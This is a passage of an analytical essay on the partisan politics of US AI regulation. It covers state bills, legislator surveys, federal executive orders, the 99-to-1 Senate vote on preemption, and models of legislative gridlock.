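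In 2019 Illinois passed a bill, with support from both parties, that required companies using AI to review video interviews to tell applicants and get their consent. A 2021 amendment required employers who relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment, although it had no means of enforcement and a Republican member defended it as a minimal burden.

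A 2021 Colorado bill required insurers to test their use of AI in pricing and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it. No academics testified. Legislators saw business on one side and progressive groups on the other, and voted accordingly. A year later, six academics supported a Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it.

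Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem" for an established policy area, such as insurance or criminal justice, with its own interest groups, favoured remedies and habitual disagreements. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, so legislators did not treat it purely as a crime issue, on which the parties already disagreed.

It is unclear from these cases which trigger matters most. The two Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses and policy area, and the Illinois amendment introduced both a stricter tool and the question of race. Any of these differences could have reduced Republican support. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so they could not observe debates in which a trigger kept a bill from passing. But the Colorado votes show that legislators in one state can divide by party over one AI bill and work together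 on another a year later.

### What state legislators thought before ChatGPT

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators and received answers from 129 (about 2%) in 44 states. None of the respondents were from California or Texas, and 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The table shows some of the answers by party.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
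|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Prefer formal government regulation to looser oversight | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of work | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use of AI | 51% | 18% | 33 |
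| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |

The sample contained roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so only gaps of about 18 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps on formal regulation, police use and weapons are all wider than that. The smaller gaps could reflect no real difference, or a difference of 10 or 15 points that the survey was too small to detect. Jacobson and colleagues also found no significant party difference in support for regulating AI immediately, which 65% of legislators wanted, or for requiring companies to assess the risks of certain products, which 45% supported. With a sample this small, those results do not show that the parties agreed.

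Republicans were about 31 points less supportive than Democrats of building up the government's own AI expertise, and they gave much more weight to the views of private companies. But on specific questions of ethics or national security, members of both parties were about equally willing to listen to academics.

Legislators broadly agreed that AI needed attention but disagreed about how much power the state should have over it. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early cooperation was a "pseudo-consensus". A Republican might accept a notice requirement because it gives tacit approval to the technology or heads off something stricter. A Democrat might accept the same requirement as a first step toward further regulation, in which case the two would vote together only until someone proposed the next step.

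### Subsystem shopping

Jacobson and colleagues use the term *subsystem shopping* for efforts by a bill's promoters to attach a new issue to the policy area that gives it the best chance of success. It resembles venue shopping, in which campaigners choose a favourable institution, such as a court instead of a legislature, but in subsystem shopping they choose the policy area in which people understand the issue. AI suits this method because it touches many policy areas.

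In Idaho a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over algorithms the state had used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some legislators who had opposed regulating the pretrial software became interested. The bill was now less about criminal justice and more about government use of AI, which worried Republicans who distrust government.

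The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, had also helped draft the bill. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the software might encourage. Republicans could therefore vote to regulate AI while siding with an established industry.

Subsystem shopping is deliberate, but it is usually meant to pass a bill, and any effect on party division is incidental. Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunities for it later narrowed because AI developers learned to coordinate their lobbying and legislators moved from notice and consent to stronger rules.

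### Biden's order and the House task force

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report the results of safety tests to the government. The order didn't need a vote in Congress, so no Republican had to support it or had a reason to defend it later. It also told federal agencies to guard against discrimination by AI. It thus combined binding requirements with a focus on discrimination, which had divided legislators in Illinois and Colorado. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said imposed left-wing ideas on AI development.

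Congress did not divide over AI at once. In May 2024, Mehlman and Perault argued in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* that the main disagreement over AI was between people who trusted government to write good rules and people who feared that rules would protect large companies from competition. Each party had members on both sides. The Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and the Republican senator John Thune, who had failed to work together on app stores or online news, introduced a joint bill on AI accountability. When another Democratic senator proposed a new federal agency for AI, the Republican representative Jay Obernolte and the Democratic representative Zoe Lofgren both preferred to give existing agencies more resources. The House task force published its joint recommendations that December, 14 months after Biden's order, so the order alone can't explain why cooperation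 ended.

Safety advocates still disagree about how much harm the order did. Some believe that by working through one administration, they created lasting Republican opposition to a cause that had been fairly nonpartisan. Others think Republicans opposed it only weakly, as part of their broader rejection of Biden's record, and were waiting to hear what Donald Trump thought. Events in 2026 support the second view, since Republicans in the White House and Congress proposed their own testing schemes that year.

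### "AI safety" and the dispute over "woke" chatbots

The term "AI safety" had meanwhile become part of an older dispute. According to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, researchers first used it for the danger that an advanced system would develop aims hostile to humanity. Ethics specialists later warned about biased algorithms in lending, hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies added guardrails meant to stop their systems from producing hate speech, lies or dangerous instructions.

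Some guardrails went too far. An image generator designed to show more than white faces could depict the American founding fathers as black, and people on the right took such results as proof that large technology companies had built "woke" AI. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, led an effort to redefine safety as removing such guardrails. He argued that AI should not be taught to say untrue things, even when the truth is politically incorrect.

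"AI safety" now covered several different problems, including censorship, which already divided the parties. A Republican who heard about "AI safety testing" in 2024 could reasonably have wondered whether officials would check a model for help with bioweapons or for conservative opinions. It is unclear how many people made that connection. Pew still found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned about AI in June 2025, so the dispute had evidently not reassured Republican voters about the technology, and it may have damaged the term "AI safety" more than support for reducing AI's risks.

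### From repeal to partial oversight

Trump repealed Biden's AI order when he returned to office in January 2025. CSPC (2025), a think tank that studies the presidency, describes the repeal as a marked shift away from safety requirements. In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Later that year, the administration changed the name of the federal body that tests AI models from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

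In 2026 the administration moved part of the way back toward government oversight of AI. In April the AI company Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. This alarmed federal officials, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The White House drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days to review advanced models before release, and invited AI executives to watch Trump sign it in May. The White House cancelled the ceremony after overnight pressure from Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted".

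Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. It asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for up to 30 days and rules out mandatory licensing. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the change to a compromise within the administration between national-security officials and opponents of regulation. The dispute over this order was therefore largely among Trump's own officials and allies.

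The order avoided most of the triggers. It used a soft policy tool, and its title referred to "security" rather than "safety". It also defined the problem as cyberattacks and had the National Security Agency decide which models to cover. This placed AI testing in national defence, where Republicans are comfortable with government power.

By September the two parties were offering very different policies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both progressives, proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in most fields, and creating a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Casar's bill would also halt the training of advanced systems until the department had its staff and safety rules in place. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could face up to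 20 years in prison (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Six days after Sanders introduced the Senate version, Vance presented another executive order and an accord with the industry. Vance prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Many Republicans would object to a new department with criminal penalties whatever they thought of superintelligence.

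Other AI proposals still drew support from both parties. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance legislation on energy permits and the effect of data centres on electricity bills, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties criticized how the administration policed sales of AI chips to China and pushed for stricter export controls.

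Where AI bills go next depends partly on committee politics. Lau and colleagues report that some Democrats favoured a special panel on AI for the new Congress, but several incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. Without the panel, existing committees will divide the bills among themselves, and each bill may become involved in the disputes of the committee that receives it.

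### When a president takes a position

Presidents can divide Congress simply by taking up an issue. The political scientist Frances Lee tested this idea in *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), using Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. Lee argues that because the president is a party's most visible leader, a successful presidential initiative tends to benefit members of that party, while members of the other party gain little and may suffer. Members of both parties therefore have a reason to vote along party lines regardless of the bill's content.

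The parties were further apart on items from the president's agenda even when Lee controlled for the content of each issue and analysed votes on ideologically divisive issues separately. These checks address the possibility that presidents seek conflict on subjects where the parties already disagree. Lee's book *Beyond Ideology* also examines whether division over a topic makes presidents more likely to take it up.

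*Does Presidential Intervention Undermine Consensus for NASA?* (Dreier, 2016) reports that Lee found the effect was smallest on subjects where the parties already had clear positions, such as the government's role in the economy, and largest on space, science and technology. Dreier, who works on space policy, points to the opposing party's hostile reception of human spaceflight plans from George H. W. Bush, George W. Bush and Barack Obama.

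AI rules are both technology policy and business regulation. A president's endorsement of a testing bill could divide senators sharply if they see the bill as technology policy. If they see it as business regulation, they may already be divided, and the endorsement would add little to the division.

Biden's order fits Lee's account fairly well. In YouGov's July 2023 poll, the two parties' voters had been about equally likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, so Biden did not choose an issue that already divided them. Republicans then made repealing the order a party promise. Trump's record fits less well. He wanted to limit state regulation of AI, but Senate Republicans helped reject the ten-year block on state rules. When Trump endorsed voluntary testing in June 2026, prominent Democrats did not turn against testing. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker in September to delay a recess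 until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

The Democratic response doesn't refute Lee's explanation, because calling a president's measure too weak is also a way to deny the president credit. But Democrats who sincerely wanted stronger rules would respond the same way. Lee's method can't yet distinguish these motives for AI, because it needs many recorded votes and an executive order produces none. Her explanation also concerns politicians' incentives, so the votes it predicts may be strategic opposition rather than negative polarization.

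### Whether the parties were bound to divide

A sceptic could offer a simpler explanation, that Democrats generally favour regulating business and Republicans generally don't, so they were always going to disagree once someone proposed serious AI rules. The state legislators' survey supports this, since the 29-point gap on formal regulation existed before most Americans had used a chatbot. The early cooperation doesn't refute it. If legislators agreed only on weak rules, their disagreement would emerge as proposals became stronger, even without party cues.

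The two accounts predict different things when the content of a rule and the identity of its sponsor come apart.

| Observation | If parties disagree about regulation | If party cues drive the split |
|---|---|---|
| The other party's leader proposes the same text | Support stays about the same | Support moves with the sponsor |
| A president champions a cheap, weak measure | Both parties accept it | The opposing party resists it |
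| A Republican president proposes strict rules | Republicans resist | Many Republicans come round |
| No party leader has taken a position | The usual gap over regulation appears | The gap is small |

Some evidence supports the last row. In the Demand Progress poll, the party gap was much narrower on regulating AI than on regulating business in general, whereas a standing disagreement about regulation should have produced a similar gap on both. Such a disagreement also doesn't explain why the Republican local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues became more supportive of AI regulation between 2022 and 2023. But a Democrat was president at the time, so a simple account based on cues doesn't easily explain the shift either.

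The history of CAISI comes closest to the first row. Before ChatGPT, Republican state legislators were much less supportive than Democrats of building government expertise in AI. By November 2026, House Republicans hoped to write CAISI into law with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. By then the institute had changed its name and answered to a Republican president, which fits the cue account. But Mythos had also given legislators a new reason to want models tested. Vedomosti also presents the bill as an attempt to lock in weak regulation before Democrats take control of the House, and a Republican who dislikes regulation could support it for that reason alone.

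Views about regulation seem to explain the form of Republican proposals. Trump administration officials who wanted oversight had to settle for a voluntary scheme after a fight with people on their own side. But some Republicans support compulsory measures. Crowell & Moring reports that members of both parties back bills that would require leading developers to adopt a risk management framework, and many Republicans want to tighten export controls, which severely restrict business. The parties were probably bound to argue about how strict AI rules should be, but they were much less certain to argue about whether the government should test dangerous models at all.

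The new Congress could provide a cleaner test of whether opposition is partisan. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and could reintroduce the Republican text on CAISI unchanged. If its Republican supporters then vote against it, a general dislike of regulation can't be the reason. Trump has said that he would become "Mr. Veto" and refuse legislation led by Democrats (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). If he vetoed a bill that his own party wrote, it would be hard to explain as a disagreement about regulation.

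## Who gains when risk mitigation becomes partisan

An opponent of an AI rule can defeat it without persuading most voters, or even most legislators, that it is bad. A federal bill has to survive several separate decisions, and losing any one of them leaves the law unchanged. The opponent therefore gains from a partisan fight if it changes the result of a single decision. Companies that want no new rules have this incentive whether or not any of them act on it.

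### The steps a bill must pass

A bill normally starts in a committee, which receives far more bills than it can pursue. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that the chair, who belongs to the majority party, chooses which ones the committee will work on. A majority of the committee must then vote to send a bill to the full chamber.

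In the House, the majority party's leaders generally decide which bills get a vote. Most of those bills go through a fast procedure that allows no floor amendments and requires the support of two-thirds of the members voting. Leaders bring other bills to the floor through the Rules Committee, where their party outnumbers the other nine to four, and those bills can then pass by a simple majority. A bill that loses its supporters in one party may no longer have enough votes for the fast procedure.

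Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate because that is how many it takes to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority refuses to end debate. Opponents can typically filibuster a bill twice, first when the Senate decides whether to take it up and again on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) notes that senators once had to keep talking to hold up a bill but can now simply object. Budget reconciliation bills, which deal with taxes and spending, need only a simple majority.

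Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which Congress rarely achieves.

Suppose a bill faces five decisions that could each stop it, and has an 80% chance of surviving each. If the chances are independent, it has about a 33% chance of becoming law. An opponent who cuts the chance at one step from 80% to 40% halves the overall chance to about 16%, and can pick the step where this is easiest. Whoever prefers the status quo has an advantage because the bill fails if it loses at any step. Real decisions affect each other, so these figures show only the direction of that advantage.

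### Veto players and pivotal votes

Political scientists have two standard ways of analysing this advantage. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) defines veto players as the people or bodies who must all agree before a law can change. The US constitution makes the president, the House and the Senate veto players. Large changes become impossible when there are many veto players, when they want very different things, and when each is united internally. Tsebelis calls this condition policy stability and takes no general view on whether it is good, since whether people want it depends on whether they like the current law.

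Polarization can push existing veto players apart and make each party more united, though it doesn't add a veto player. The filibuster increases the effect. LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock* describes it as a fourth veto that usually lets both Senate parties block bills. A party with 45 senators can use that veto only if at least 41 of them stay united, which is easier when the bill has become the other party's cause.

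The other approach identifies the decisive voter. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Keith Krehbiel argued that the decisive vote on a bill is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. If all 100 senators were lined up from the one who wants the weakest AI rules to the one who wants the strictest, a bill to tighten the rules would need the 41st senator, because senators 41 to 100 make up the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and a bill to loosen them would need the 60th.

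Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no rule) to 10, and the 41st senator wants 4 while the 60th wants 6. An existing rule between 4 and 6 can't change, because the 41st senator will object to a stricter rule and the 60th to a looser one. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval. If the parties move apart until the two senators want 2 and 8, the interval grows from 2 points to 6. A moderate status quo is therefore hard to move, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

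If no rule exists, however, this model predicts a weaker law rather than none. A senator who wants a strictness of 2 would prefer any law below 4 to no law, because 4 and 0 are equally far from 2. The bill's supporters could therefore win the 41st vote by weakening the bill to just under 4, assuming the House and the president agreed. Negative polarization can prevent this compromise, because a senator who objects to the bill's sponsor, or fears voters who do, may still oppose a milder bill.

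Krehbiel's model includes ideology but not party loyalty, and for years researchers found little support for its main prediction, that a wider gridlock interval means fewer laws. Gray and Jenkins (2017) retested the prediction in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* by separating major laws that involve ideology from those that don't. They found that when the interval was wider, Congress passed fewer ideological laws and more non-ideological ones. Perhaps legislators who can't agree on party disputes turn to other work. If so, a divided Congress may still be able to pass a rule on testing AI models as long as its members see the rule as technical, and an opponent of the rule would gain by making them see it as ideological.

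### A Senate with 50 members in each party

Polarization can stop a bill. In a hypothetical Senate, for example, party A and party B each have 50 members, and every supporter of the bill will also vote to end debate on it.

| Case | Supporters in party A | Supporters in party B | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before polarization | 33 | 33 | 66 | Passes |
| Polarized, few supporters in B | 48 | 10 | 58 | Fails, two votes short |
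| Polarized, more supporters in B | 48 | 18 | 66 | Has the votes, but may never get a vote if B controls the chamber |

When support moves from 33 and 33 to 48 and 10, party A gains 15 supporters and party B loses 23. Party A can't make up the difference, because only 17 of its 50 members didn't already support the bill. With ten supporters left in party B, the bill needs every member of party A, so its two holdouts are enough to defeat it. If party B's support fell to nine, the bill would fail even if every member of party A supported it.

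With 48 votes from party A and 18 from party B, the bill has 66 votes, as many as before the parties divided. But 32 of party B's 50 members now oppose it. If party B controls the chamber, which in an evenly split Senate depends on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, its leader has to decide whether to spend time on a bill that most of the party's members dislike. This problem didn't arise when each party supplied 33 votes, because most members of both parties wanted the bill.

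Polarization stops a bill when the bill loses votes that the other party has too few members to replace, or when the people who set the agenda gain a reason to leave the bill off it. Division alone does not stop legislation, since a party with 60 loyal senators can end a filibuster without help, and the last bill in the table has as many supporters as the first. Agenda control is looser in the Senate, where senators can often attach a proposal to an unrelated bill, than in the House, where leaders can usually prevent such amendments. Even 66 Senate votes would not be enough to override a veto, because two-thirds of 100 senators is 67.

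Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027 and will need four Republicans to end a filibuster. *Why I'm Nervous as Hell*, an opinion column in The New Republic, argues that three may be willing but that the fourth will be very hard to find, because that senator would cast the deciding vote and could expect a well-financed challenger in the next Republican primary and hostile coverage from Fox News. The column is about health subsidies and the minimum wage, and its pessimism may not apply to AI, on which some Republicans have sponsored their own bills. But its argument implies that an opponent can block a bill by frightening the one Republican whose vote would complete the 60, without turning all 44 against it.

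A minority can also overuse its power to block. The filibuster is a Senate practice rather than part of the constitution, and a simple majority can change it. LegBranch notes that it has lasted partly because senators choose not to filibuster when doing so would provoke reform. In December 2026 Democrats were divided over changing the rule, according to Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*

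### Politicians, fundraisers, media and advocates

Party leaders can gain from a bill that fails. After winning re-election as the Senate Democrats' leader in December 2026, Chuck Schumer promised to bring bills to the floor and show Americans "who's standing in the way", according to The New Republic's *The Bar for Chuck Schumer Was Just Raised*. Schumer was talking mainly about the economy, but the reasoning applies to any popular measure. If a mild AI bill passes with votes from both parties, both can take credit for it. If the other party blocks a stricter bill, its members have to defend that vote at the next election. A leader who cares most about that election may therefore prefer the stricter bill even when the mild one would do more to lower risk.

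Partisan opposition also benefits some members of the majority by sparing them the deciding vote. LegBranch suggests that senators often defend the filibuster because they fear being in that position. A Democrat who privately doubts an AI testing rule, or who has donors in the industry, can safely vote for it while Republicans are certain to block it. If Republicans stopped blocking it, that senator would have to choose between the party's voters and those doubts or donors.

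Fundraisers and partisan media may also benefit from the conflict. An appeal for money is easier to write when it names an enemy, and a vote along party lines makes a simpler story than an argument over how to audit a model. It is unclear how much money or attention AI disputes have brought them, and they have the same incentive on almost every subject.

Candidates can use AI as a campaign issue to divide the other side. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) encouraged candidates of either party to campaign against harms linked to AI. It called AI an emerging wedge issue and suggested that opposition to data centres could divide Trump's own coalition. A wedge issue separates a party's leaders from some of its voters, so this would politicize AI without setting one party against the other. AI could still become partisan if only one party's candidates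 took the advice.

Some safety advocates also want a more public political fight. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht says in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that they believe quiet work with officials can achieve little more, and that politicians will act only if organized voters reward them for it. An advocacy group may also gain members and donations from a public fight that does nothing to advance the rules it wants. Leicht opposes building such a movement, partly because campaigners with other grievances against technology companies could take it over. Legislators could then satisfy the movement with popular measures that do little about severe risks.

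### McConnell on withholding support

Mitch McConnell, then the Senate's Republican minority leader, was unusually frank about why a party might refuse to cooperate. In a profile by Joshua Green in The Atlantic, which Hot Air's *Was McConnell the indispensable man?* (2011) discussed, he explained why Republicans had kept away from President Obama's main proposals. Roll Call's *McConnells Own Words on Senate Gridlock* (2012) reprints his words: "We worked very hard to keep our fingerprints off of these proposals." McConnell reasoned that if a measure carried a "bipartisan" tag, people would assume that the two sides had settled their differences and broadly agreed on the way forward, but without the tag they would know that a great debate was taking place.

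The New Republic's *McConnell The Master* explains why obstruction might work. If a bill has no support from one party and the other spends months arguing over it, voters who rely on such signs conclude that the bill is probably bad. They also tend to blame the party in power, so the minority faces little backlash for obstructing.

McConnell's tactic was similar to negative polarization but not quite the same, because it took away a sign of agreement that might have reassured Democrats and independents as well as Republicans. A united refusal can also provoke negative polarization among Republican voters by marking the bill as the Democrats' cause.

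The tactic did not stop Obama's health law. Democrats and their allies held 60 seats when the Senate passed it, so they could end debate without Republican votes. Green gave McConnell much of the credit for the Republican victories in the 2010 elections, but the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and the economy was weak.

Commentators also disagreed about how the Republicans' refusal to negotiate affected the law's content. Ezra Klein's column *Learning about the GOP's intentions from honest cynic Mitch McConnell* (Bangor Daily News, 2011) argued that it made the law more conservative, because Democrats needed the votes of all their own moderates, each of whom could demand changes. The New Republic's *The Drawback Of The McConnell Method* argued that it left Republicans with a more liberal law than they could have negotiated.

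The two accounts imply different strategies for an opponent of AI rules. On Klein's account, withholding votes weakens a bill even if it passes. On the other account, withholding votes helps only if the bill dies, so a company facing a majority that can pass the bill alone would do better to have friendly legislators help negotiate it. McConnell's statement shows that at least one party leader deliberately used the general tactic, but showing that anyone has used it on AI would require evidence from AI politics.

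### Why opponents of a rule may prefer obscurity

Opponents of regulation sometimes want to avoid a public fight. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a fight that draws a crowd. The onlookers outnumber the fighters, so the result depends on how many of them join in and on which side. The losing side therefore has a reason to draw them in, while the winning side would rather keep the fight private.

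A company that opposes AI rules gets what it wants as long as Congress does nothing. If a testing bill is stuck in committee, a partisan attack would only draw attention to it from voters, most of whom want more regulation. The attack makes more sense against a bill that is about to pass, such as the one with 66 votes in the example. Polarizing an issue is therefore mostly a tactic for opponents who expect to lose if it stays out of public view. It is also risky for them, because they can't control which voters join a public dispute or what those voters care about.

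A lack of public opposition to a bill is poor evidence that nobody is blocking it. A committee chair can kill a bill by never scheduling a hearing, without a speech, an advertisement or a recorded vote.

### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

Companies that want preemption, by contrast, need a bill to pass. In May 2025 the House passed a version of President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta made this moratorium a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also backed it.

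Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, promoted the measure in the Senate, where it was tied to federal broadband money. The tie gave states a reason to comply. It also helped satisfy the rule that reconciliation bills must deal with spending and revenue, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) explains. States that regulated AI heavily would have lost access to $500 million for AI projects, and Democrats argued that the wording also put a much larger broadband fund at risk.

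State attorneys general, governors and advocacy groups from across the political spectrum objected to the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*. Cruz negotiated a milder version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she withdrew from the deal and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July. Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reports that only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

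The vote count overstates how many senators opposed the moratorium. Only Tillis voted to keep it, so Cruz, who had promoted it, must have voted to remove it, presumably because it was already lost. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so if all of them wanted it removed, only four Republican votes were needed.

Public attention seems to have helped defeat the moratorium on state AI regulation. Leicht credits popular support for AI regulation, which reached Republican senators through Blackburn and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large following on the right. Leicht thinks this worked because legislators believed the opposition was genuine, and because the moratorium's supporters had no good answer to it. Republicans could agree with Blackburn's objection without siding with Democrats. She warned that the ban could let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and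 conservatives", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

Attention was not the only cause. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the threat to popular internet grants. A senator could hold both objections without hearing from voters. Still, the episode shows that the industry can lose badly when an AI dispute becomes prominent and does not follow party lines.

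Preemption's supporters then tried to add it to the annual defence bill, but gave up in December 2025 after opposition from Democrats and several Republicans. By March 2026 they hoped to attach it to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Putting a measure in a large bill on another subject fits Schattschneider's idea that some interests prefer obscurity. But legislators of all kinds use defence and reconciliation bills for measures that could not pass alone, because Congress has to pass a defence bill every year and reconciliation avoids the 60-vote requirement.

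### When the rule is already law

Once a safety rule becomes law, its opponents have to win at every step to undo it. Only Congress, not the executive branch, can preempt state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026). California's or New York's rules therefore survive if the two parties in Congress can't agree. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank, warning that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", because states keep adding different laws.

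Partisan deadlock can hurt companies that want a single national standard. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. If the partnership fails and the bill then stalls, companies will still face different rules in different states. Polarization can therefore benefit a firm that wants no rules anywhere while hurting one that wants a single set of rules.

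A state can still weaken its own AI law when Washington is gridlocked. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it and before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits were part of a wider campaign against state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, and had made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. This fits Tsebelis's expectation that officials and judges become more active when legislatures can't change the law.

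Gridlock protects some federal safety measures more than others. Congress has to pass a new law to repeal a statute. An executive order lasts only until a president revokes it, as happened to Biden's order on AI. An agency that tests AI models needs money from Congress every year, so opponents can weaken it by refusing to renew or increase its budget.

Even a law that is safe from repeal can lose its value as the technology changes. Many proposals apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Leicht argues that a movement built around a threshold of about 10^25 operations, for example, would already have an unworkable demand. A law with the same threshold would be just as out of date, and the gridlock that prevented its repeal would also make it impossible to correct.

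## Whether opponents of AI rules polarize the issue on purpose

Some opponents of AI rules could gain from a partisan fight, but that doesn't prove that they try to start one. People mainly suspect David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. Sacks has repeatedly attacked proposed AI rules and the people behind them, and in November 2026 he described AI legislation as a way for Democrats to bring about censorship. But when the White House tried to stop a safety bill in Utah, it appealed privately to Republicans and didn't need to divide the parties.

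### The claim and its premises

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that industries threatened by climate policy spent decades and billions of dollars making it look like a left-wing cause, because "a polarized issue is a stalled issue". The author expects hostile actors to do the same to AI safety, but doesn't accuse any particular company or official of having started.

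Critics of Sacks usually don't accuse him of polarizing the issue on purpose. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement from the group that Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way", but Sacks could block laws without turning one party against the other. Safety groups interviewed by Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, thought that Sacks and an OpenAI executive were trying to intimidate them. In Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, the charge is that large technology companies use divide-and-conquer tactics on people worried about AI ethics and people worried about AI safety, not on political parties.

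The strongest version of the claim is that members of the tech right present AI safety as a Democratic cause because they want risk mitigation blocked and expect a party fight to block it, and that Republicans then abandon rules they would otherwise have supported. Each part of this claim needs its own evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Some actors want risk mitigation blocked | They oppose even mild rules and won't name changes that would satisfy them |
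| They expect partisan division to block it | A strategy document, testimony from colleagues, or a frank admission like Mitch McConnell's |
| They act to create that division | They attach a party label to rules that both parties support, although other arguments are available |
| The action works | Republicans who hear the message drop their support more than similar Republicans who don't |

The gap between the parties on AI rules could grow without anyone intending it, and a partisan speech may do nothing to widen it. Party labels are also weak evidence of intent, because people in American politics use them constantly. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain critic of AI rules is polarizing the issue on purpose. If deliberate polarizers call their opponents left-wing 90% of the time and sincere critics do so 50% of the time, hearing the label should raise the observer's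 estimate only to about 44%. Calling a bill left-wing would be stronger evidence if Republicans had helped write it, because a sincere critic would have less reason to use the label.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that described advanced AI as something people grow without fully understanding it. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

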